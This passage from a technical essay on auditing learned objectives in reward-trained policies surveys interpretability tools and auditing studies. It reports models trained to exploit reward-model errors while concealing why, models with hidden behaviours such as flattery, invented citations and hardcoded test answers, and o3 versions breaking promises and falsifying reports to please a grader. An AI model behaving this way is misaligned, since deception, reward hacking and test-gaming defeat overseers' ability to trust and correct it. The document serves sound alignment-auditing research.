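Accuracy on easy comparisons fell partly because the edit made those models rely less on formatting, which had been helping them get some answers right. The small change on normal comparisons suggests that the edit did little general damage. If formatting no longer mattered, accuracy on easy and hard comparisons should be about equal, but the gap only shrank from 41.9 points to 29.5. The ten features account for less than a third of the original gap. The rest may come from other features, or from differences in style that the 500 pairs didn't include.

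As an alternative to sparse features, the researchers subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain activations. Overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, and on Skywork the bias reversed, with accuracy of 20.8% on easy comparisons and 81.5% on hard ones. They attribute this to the raw difference mixing formatting with content. But some of the damage may come from subtracting the difference at every selected layer. The difference at each layer already includes what earlier layers passed on, so they probably removed it several times. The main results also lack a control using ten randomly chosen features.

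A feature can have different uses in different models. The researchers took features they had found in Skywork and suppressed them in another reward model, Tulu. Tulu's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on hard comparisons but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on easy ones. An auditor who finds a child feature in one reward model therefore has to test it again in the next, even if both have the same base model.

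The method may be harder to apply to preferences that depend on the audience. Its autoencoders were trained on the base model and reconstructed the reward models' activations well only in the first ten layers. This was enough for formatting because most of the relevant features were in layers 1 to 3, where a network handles symbols such as asterisks. A preference that depends on both the reader and the answer probably forms in later layers, so an auditor would likely need an autoencoder trained on the reward model.

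### What the reconstruction leaves out

*SteerRM* replaces the activation with the autoencoder's edited reconstruction. With $\varepsilon = h - \hat h$ as before, removing one feature this way gives

$$h' = \hat h - z_i d_i = h - \varepsilon - z_i d_i ,$$

so the edit deletes the reconstruction error along with the feature. In the layers they used, reconstruction alone moved the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average. The subtraction at the start of this section keeps $\varepsilon$ in place and avoids the problem. If an auditor does use replacement, the comparison should be with the unedited reconstruction rather than the original model.

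The information an autoencoder loses can matter a great deal. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a leading autoencoder into a language model usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed with the general point but replied that the conversion into computing power is hard to do reliably. The estimate is over two years old, and newer autoencoders may lose less, but what they lose could still include a distinction between audiences.

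### Splitting, absorption and unstable features

A larger dictionary may also split "the user is a child" into separate features for toddlers, schoolchildren and teenagers. Ablating any one of them would have a small effect, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the policy hardly uses information about the audience.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the model represents a child user with a direction $c$ and dangerous chemicals with a direction $k$, both of length one and at right angles. For a child's question about bleach, the activation contains $c + k$. A dictionary with separate features for the two directions needs both, each with strength 1, to reconstruct this activation. If the dictionary also has a combined feature along $(c + k)/\sqrt{2}$, that feature alone reconstructs it perfectly with strength 1.41. Any penalty on the number or total strength of active features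 therefore favours the combined one. The child feature then activates on a child's questions about dinosaurs and homework but not on the question about bleach. Ablating it there changes nothing, even though the model represents the child and may well be using that information.

A model may represent age as a curve rather than a single direction. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) discuss features that vary continuously. For example, a network might represent midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday. If ages lie along a curve, no set of points on it is more natural than any other. One autoencoder might then learn features for ages 5, 9 and 14, and another for 7 and 12, and both would describe the activations fairly well.

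Dictionaries do differ in practice. In the comparison of Llama and Qwen described earlier, one of the two political features appeared in only two of three training runs. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's guide to the field, says that different teams mapping the same model reported different results. It adds that features that seemed precise proved vaguer on closer inspection, so a feature for "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

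### When a label fits only some of the examples

A feature's label can be wrong even for the texts on which the feature is most active. GPT-4o-mini labeled one of the features that *SteerRM* suppressed "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts", but in the published examples the feature is active on the pairs of asterisks that mark bold type. An auditor who searched the labels for "formatting" would have missed it.

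*Circuits Updates* distinguishes two measures of how well a label fits a feature. Specificity is the chance that the concept is present when the feature is active, and sensitivity is the chance that the feature is active when the concept is present. Reading the texts that activate a feature most strongly tests only specificity. To measure sensitivity, the researchers had Claude rate how relevant each of four concepts was to 160,000 snippets of ordinary text, then checked whether the matching feature was active on the relevant ones. The features didn't fully match their labels, and there was some evidence that several features together represented one broad topic. For one concept, the Golden Gate Bridge, they found too few relevant snippets to measure anything.

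A feature labelled "text addressed to a child" could have high specificity but low sensitivity, and absorption can cause this pattern. The auditor should collect prompts from children on many topics, without using the feature's activations to choose them, and report the share of prompts on which the feature is active. A low share for one topic would suggest looking for a feature that combines that topic with a child audience.

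### Neurons instead of a learned dictionary

The auditor can avoid some of these problems by working with the network's own neurons. This requires no extra training, so there is no reconstruction error or random seed. Neurons also keep their position during ordinary fine-tuning, so the auditor can compare neuron 2,760 before and after the reward training without a crosscoder to match neurons between the two models.

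*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. The paper uses this to answer the usual objection to interpreting single neurons, that one neuron responds to many unrelated things. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a question about password-cracking software and on one about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. An automatic description based on when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

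Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests neurons on safety tasks. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. This last result is the most relevant here, because a policy trained with an audience-conditioned reward is also a fine-tuned model with a behaviour to find, but none of the hidden behaviours in the post concerns the reader's age.

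*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from Goodfire, gives similar evidence for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single main role, though some had unrelated roles. Given a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But the descriptions worked best for the strongest activations, so neurons have a version of the same labelling problem.

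Their colleague Nick Cammarata makes the broadest claim. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, the crowding of many features into too few dimensions. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in the older GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. In the same article, Nanda objects that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, since neurons may do something different in combination. This is a serious concern for audience-conditioned rewards, because the child-safety preference in the earlier toy example depended on a child label and a safer answer occurring together, and a neuron for each could look harmless.

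Interpretability teams at two of the largest laboratories have moved away from complete decompositions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems where it could measure progress directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that Anthropic's team would focus on safety work likely to pay off within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers need to monitor activations. These decisions are weak evidence against sparse autoencoders, because a tool can fail to explain a whole network and still find one useful feature. But they suggest that an auditor shouldn't wait for a complete dictionary.

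Anthropic has another way to find candidates. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions mention user traits, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from context, so they might mention that a user seems to be a child even if the dictionary has no feature for it. The auditor would still have to confirm the finding with an intervention, because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions.

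### When no audience feature turns up

Finding no feature for the audience in a dictionary is weaker evidence than finding one that passes the tests, because the feature could be split, absorbed, spread over a curve, lost in the reconstruction error or present at another layer.

A feature could also be missing from the autoencoder because it is too rare. *Circuits Updates* describes an autoencoder with 13 million features, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. The model it was trained on, Claude, could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections, so the researchers estimated that Claude had at least a hundred times more features than the autoencoder had found. An autoencoder may therefore lack a feature for "the user is a child who has already been hurt", even though "the user is a child" is presumably common enough to appear.

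Suppose that a search finds a real audience feature 60% of the time, and that a false one passes all the tests 5% of the time. If the auditor starts with a 50% probability that the policy has such a feature, a successful search raises it to 92%, while a failed search lowers it only to 30%. A success is the stronger evidence here because false features rarely pass the tests. Without those tests, almost any search through thousands of features would find something, so a success would mean very little.

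An auditor can also measure the 60%. They could train a copy of the policy to behave differently for children in a known way, perhaps by always mentioning a grown-up, and see how often the search finds the responsible feature. A missed feature also matters less if the auditor has measured the audience interaction directly. If swapping the label moves the short answer's lead by three points and no feature explains the change, the distinction exists but the dictionary does not capture it.

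### Checks with seeds, random directions and new prompts

The auditor can check whether a feature depends on the particular training run by training the autoencoder with several random seeds, say five, and matching features between runs by the cosine between their directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the best match for a given direction among 16,384 random ones has a cosine of only about 0.06, so a match of 0.8 is far higher than chance would produce. Features that split differently in each run may have no good match. In that case, the auditor can ablate the 20 features with the largest audience-interaction scores together in every run. If the audience difference shrinks by a similar amount each time, the finding doesn't depend on how a particular run split the features.

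Intervening along a random direction, at the same strength as the real feature, shows how much an intervention does regardless of what the feature means. This is a weak test, because most directions in such a large space overlap very little with anything the model uses. A stricter test compares the feature with others from the same dictionary that are active about as often and as strongly. If the child feature were no different from 99 such features, it would have a 1% chance of shrinking the audience difference the most, provided the auditor chose it beforehand.

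The auditor usually chooses a feature by looking at the results, so the final measurement of its effect needs new prompts. If 1,000 features have no real effect and each is measured with a typical error of 0.2 points, the best of them will appear to remove about 0.65 points of the audience difference, but its average effect on new prompts will be zero. As with probes, the new prompts should describe the audience in different words and also cover new topics, such as fireworks instead of bleach.

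## How far an audit can identify the learned objective

A feature that passes these checks is real and the model uses it, but the model could be using it to pursue any of several objectives. The best evidence on whether auditors can tell these objectives apart comes from experiments in which one group of researchers trains a model to have an objective chosen in advance, another group investigates the model, and the first group checks the second group's answers.

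### A model trained to please reward models

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 through made-up documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors it hadn't been trained to exploit. Nothing connects these behaviours except the model's belief that reward models score them highly, so this is good evidence that the model was pursuing high scores and hadn't just learned 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it never to admit why it behaved this way.

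Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. After open exploration, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list any other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams that succeeded all found the small part of the training data that described the reward-model errors, and could then read the full list or ask the model for it. The fourth team was the only one without access to the training data.

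The fastest team, a single researcher, used sparse features to find the crucial documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then looked through the active features until they found one that responded to text about reward-model errors. But Anthropic later found that an ordinary search, which ranked training documents by how similar in meaning they were to the same sentence, worked equally well. The sentence and the documents were both about AI misbehaving, so the features may not have revealed anything hidden in the model.

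The features were more useful when the auditor started from the behaviour. If the model puts chocolate in an omelette recipe, searching the training data for similar text only turns up more recipes. But the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model errors, and switching these on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

Four teams are too few to show how much each tool contributes. The game was also easier than most real audits, because a few documents explained everything. PARED's policy, for instance, never read a description of its own reward. Even so, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an automated agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the game in only 13% of attempts. It often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling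 their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, compared auditing tools more systematically. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or inventing citations. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, had 16 runs per model with each set of tools. In each run, it questioned the model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

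| What the agent could use besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

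Access to the model's activations helped only on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and then been trained against confession using only example answers. The five tools that used activations raised the average success rate on this group from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained against confession with KTO, which also penalises bad examples, the same tools lowered the average by about 4 points. Honesty steering hurt partly because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

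Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group as a whole, but they did help the agent identify one behaviour, a hidden scepticism about AI regulation. In the easiest group, the agent identified it in one of 16 runs without them and in eight with them. With several other tools, it did so in 14 or 15. In another case, the features pointed to competitive programming problems, a good clue that the model was hardcoding answers to test cases, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour.

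One of the 14 behaviours depends on the audience. The model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this through chat, and no tool that used activations helped. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different AI companies.

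The sparse-autoencoder tool probably failed here because it examined activations from 50 generic prompts, and a feature for "the user works at Anthropic" is unlikely to be active on those. An auditor of a reward that differs for children and adults already knows which audiences to compare, and can examine features on prompts for each. The audit is harder if the policy also treats a third audience differently, such as teachers, without anyone having intended it. Having the policy write users' messages might reveal that audience before the auditor looks for features.

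### Planted biases and natural ones

Among published audits of planted behaviours, the closest to a test of child and adult audiences is one that included a bias about patient age. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) gave versions of Llama 3.1 8B one of three medical biases: choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, low doses for Asian patients, or a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women. An auditing agent investigated 163 of these models, and another model scored its conclusions from 1 to 5. The agent was best at finding the racial bias and worst at finding the age bias. Sparse features, honesty steering and a tool for reading words from activations all helped it find the racial bias, but honesty steering lowered the average score for age by 0.21.

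Without these tools, the agent's success correlated at 0.79 with the model mentioning the bias in its written reasoning. That is discouraging for an audit of PARED, because nothing in PARED's training makes the policy explain why it refuses a child.

The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. Among models with the racial bias, those that kept more of their medical accuracy revealed more about it, but among models with the gender bias, those that kept more of their conversational ability revealed less. The previous section suggested planting a known audience behaviour in a copy of the policy to measure how often a search succeeds. The auditor should plant it in several ways, because the success rate for just one could be misleading.

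Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviours that models showed on real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in one of 30 after the function's parameters were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, had to predict from the original conversation whether each edit would change the behaviour. Neither sparse features nor two tools that describe activations in words improved its predictions.

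The tools usually revealed both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not that one caused the other. Descriptions from natural language autoencoders included such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. An audience audit could have the same problem if it found active features for a child and for a refusal without showing whether the first caused the second. Karvonen and colleagues deliberately excluded steering and patching, since a predictor that could intervene might run the experiment instead of predicting its result. Their result is therefore evidence against relying on reading features, but it provides little evidence about methods that change them.

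### The grader as an audience

When the audience is a child, a policy trained on an audience-conditioned reward might learn to write what the child needs, or what it expects a grader to accept as suitable for a child. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a test for the second possibility in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

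The test trains two copies of a model, each on its own set of invented news articles, memos and other documents. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how a model behaves, so the copies have no example to imitate. Both copies then get a coding task in which they must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although they need the tool to finish it.

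Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. These are the rates at which the copies broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was far more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. Its 87% rate was close to the rate before it saw any documents, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

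For a wider comparison they used harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. If $R$ is the rate at which a model uses style $f$, the measure is

$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{other party doesn't}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{other party wants } f,\ \text{grader doesn't}),$$

where logit is the logarithm of the odds. It resembles the audience interaction, except that it compares beliefs about who wants the answer instead of labels for who will read it. Applied to the promises, it gives about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training whether the other party was users, leadership or a fictional European law. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed little, so the late version hadn't just become more responsive to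 documents in general.

Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, the leadership or users, and it usually identified the right target. It did worst on the user-pleasing version, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests, perhaps because the training hadn't fully overcome the original model's leaning. The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, and training on the documents could have changed more than the intended beliefs.

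Sparse features have been less successful on the same question. A comment under *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a post summarising the o3 study, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers tried to measure awareness of the grader with sparse autoencoders but could not. They suspect that, because the concept is complex and multi-part, their dictionaries lacked the right features or their method of interpreting features was inadequate. Natural language autoencoders and probes did detect this awareness, and steering against it reduced some habits that graders reward, mostly stylistic ones.

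### Stating the preference in the prompt

A small experiment posted on a forum seems to suggest the opposite. It used an open replication of Anthropic's reward-pleasing model, built on Llama 3.3 70B. The prompts told the model that reward models, peer reviewers or general readers preferred some feature, such as bullet points. Across 2,250 answers, the model appeared to comply 80.0% of the time for reward models, 80.0% for peer reviewers and 78.4% for general readers.

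This is weak evidence against reward-seeking, because the experiment never made the model choose between two parties. A stated preference for bullet points resembles an instruction, and a model whose only objective is to help the user would follow it regardless of whose preference it was. Højmark and colleagues found a similar result in early experiments with documents about one party at a time. Their models changed by similar amounts whichever party the documents described, even though each had been trained to please a particular one. The models' reasoning showed that they inferred that party's preferences from those of others. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a coding style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

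The forum experiment also lacked a condition with no stated preference, and its checks were loose. An answer with more than three line breaks counted as using bullet points, so many ordinary answers would have passed. Its model was trained to score well with reward models, so the equal rates may mean that the test couldn't detect reward-seeking, or that this copy had learned particular habits instead of a general aim.

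For an audience audit, the two parties could be the grader and parents. One set of documents would describe graders who reward long refusals to children and parents who want short, direct help. The other set would swap these preferences. If the policy's answers to children followed the grader's preferences in both cases, it would be hard to argue that it was simply serving children or their parents. Nobody appears to have tried this.

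### Different rewards, same policy

Even perfect knowledge of a policy's behaviour may not identify its objective. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much various kinds of data reveal about a reward when the data are unlimited. If $f$ turns a reward into the data that an observer sees, and $R^\star$ is the true reward, then every reward $R'$ with

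$$f(R') = f(R^\star)$$

fits equally well. More data of the same kind will never rule any of them out.

Under the invented scores from earlier, a policy that always picks the highest-scoring answer gives a child the short bleach answer. It would do the same if the full answer scored 2.4, just below the short answer's 2.5, so its choices show only which answer scores highest.

A policy trained with a penalty for moving away from its starting model reveals more, because it still gives the other answers some probability. If the training were perfect, rearranging the earlier formula for the best policy would give

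$$r(x,y,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x,a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,a)} + c(x,a).$$

The unknown $c(x,a)$ is the same for every answer, so it cancels when we compare two answers, just as the audience term did. An auditor who knew $\beta$ and both policies could calculate the whole audience interaction for any prompt without inspecting any features.

This formula produces a reward for any policy, including one that training has made very incoherent. The recovered reward describes how training changed the policy's answers, but it isn't evidence that the policy pursues that reward or would keep pursuing it on prompts the auditor hasn't tried.

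The ambiguity gets worse when a reward depends on what happens after the answer. Suppose the policy tells a child to fetch a grown-up, and in training a grown-up comes 90% of the time. One reward gives 1 point whatever happens. Another gives 2 points if a grown-up comes and −8 if nobody does. Both average 1 point, since $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 8 = 1$, so they favour the same policy in training. But if the child is alone in the house and nobody comes, the same advice gets 1 point under the first reward and −8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards can agree exactly in training and still differ by any amount in any new setting where actions have different consequences.

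An auditor doesn't need to know which reward is the true one if every reward that fits the evidence leads the policy to the same acceptable answers in deployment. The ambiguity matters when candidate rewards agree on the audited prompts but disagree on some that real children will send.

### Two policies that answer alike

Suppose one policy's objective is to give children what they need. Another's is to satisfy a rubric that awards one point each for using short sentences, giving no instructions about anything dangerous, and sending the child to a trusted grown-up. The short bleach answer gets all three points and is also what the child needs, so both policies produce it. They would also give the same answers about fireworks, medicines and kitchen knives, as long as a grown-up is nearby.

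Suppose a child writes, "Mum fell over and won't wake up. I'm the only one here." The rubric gives three points to "That sounds scary. Please tell a grown-up you trust." It gives only one point to "Ring 999 now. Say where you live and stay on the phone." That reply earns its point for short sentences, but it gives instructions in a dangerous situation and doesn't direct the child to someone they know. The policy that serves children tells the child to ring 999, while the other policy tells the child to find a grown-up.

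An auditor who starts with even odds between the two policies will still have even odds after a thousand prompts like the bleach question, because both policies produce the same answers. On a prompt where the first policy produces advice to ring 999 with probability 95% and the second with probability 10%, seeing that advice once raises the probability of the first policy from 50% to about 90%.

Switching off the child feature on the bleach question might make both policies give the full adult answer. That result would also leave the auditor with only a 50% chance of identifying the objective correctly.

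A third policy, which represents the grader and predicts how the grader would judge each answer, is harder to distinguish from the first. If it expects a sensible person to read the reply about the unconscious mother, it will also say to ring 999. Changing its beliefs about the grader should reveal this policy, as in the o3 experiments. That test would miss the policy that follows the rubric out of habit, which may not represent a grader at all, so an auditor also needs the unusual prompt.

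Even this pair of tests would be unreliable on some models. Højmark and colleagues give examples of a model that identified a prompt as a test of its loyalties and sided with users because it predicted that graders would reward this. They therefore put the false beliefs in documents rather than in the prompt, but they doubt that the method will keep working on models that can identify those beliefs as planted.

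### Narrowing the candidates

Auditors can gather more than one kind of evidence. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data leaves fewer possible rewards than either source alone, if each rules out rewards that the other doesn't. They also found that most sources leave similar ambiguities when they all come from one environment, and suggest using several environments. For an audience audit, that means using prompts from children in different circumstances, including children with no grown-up to ask, because more questions about bleach would add little.

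*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a probability distribution over the rewards that could explain a model's behaviour, then narrows it with further rounds of evidence. It also marks the prompts on which the inferred reward is too uncertain to trust, which an auditor could examine next. *IR³* (2026) instead fits a separate reward network to a trained policy's behaviour and looks for features in that network linked to reward hacking. An auditor would still have to check that the policy has those features too.

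Interventions on features can narrow the candidates further. Suppose the policy has a feature for "nobody else is here". If the policy serves children, turning this feature up on the bleach question should make "fetch a grown-up" less likely and direct instructions more likely. If the policy follows the rubric, turning it up should make no difference, because a response earns the rubric's point for mentioning a grown-up whether or not one is there. This experiment is more informative than switching off the child feature, because the results should differ between the two objectives.

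Varying the training runs also helps. The developer could retrain the policy without the rubric's point for mentioning a grown-up. If the policy then stops sending children to a grown-up even when they plainly need one, the advice probably came from that point and not from a wider objective of keeping them safe. The developer could also add emergencies like the one above to the original training, with a grader that marks them correctly. A policy that had learned only to mention a grown-up would lose reward and have to change, much as refitting PARED's discriminator reduced the reward for long answers.

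Højmark and colleagues point out that training on more varied prompts may not remove a reward-seeking policy. If the policy correctly anticipates the grader on the new prompts, it earns full marks there too, so training puts no pressure on it to change. More varied prompts distinguish concern for children from a fixed habit, but as long as the grader's judgments are right, they can't distinguish it from skill at pleasing the grader.

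To tell those apart, the auditor needs cases where the grader is known to be wrong, and Anthropic's 52 invented errors suggest how to make them. The auditor could train a copy of the policy on documents saying that graders of children's answers have ten odd tastes, such as a liking for any answer that mentions dinosaurs. They would then reward the copy for indulging eight of these tastes and test it on the other two. For comparison, they would train and test a second copy in the same way, starting from the model as it was before the audience-conditioned reward. If the first copy picks up the two untrained tastes much more readily, the policy had probably already learned from the original reward to look for what graders like. Learning only to look after children would not explain why a policy brings up dinosaurs when a child's mother won't wake up.
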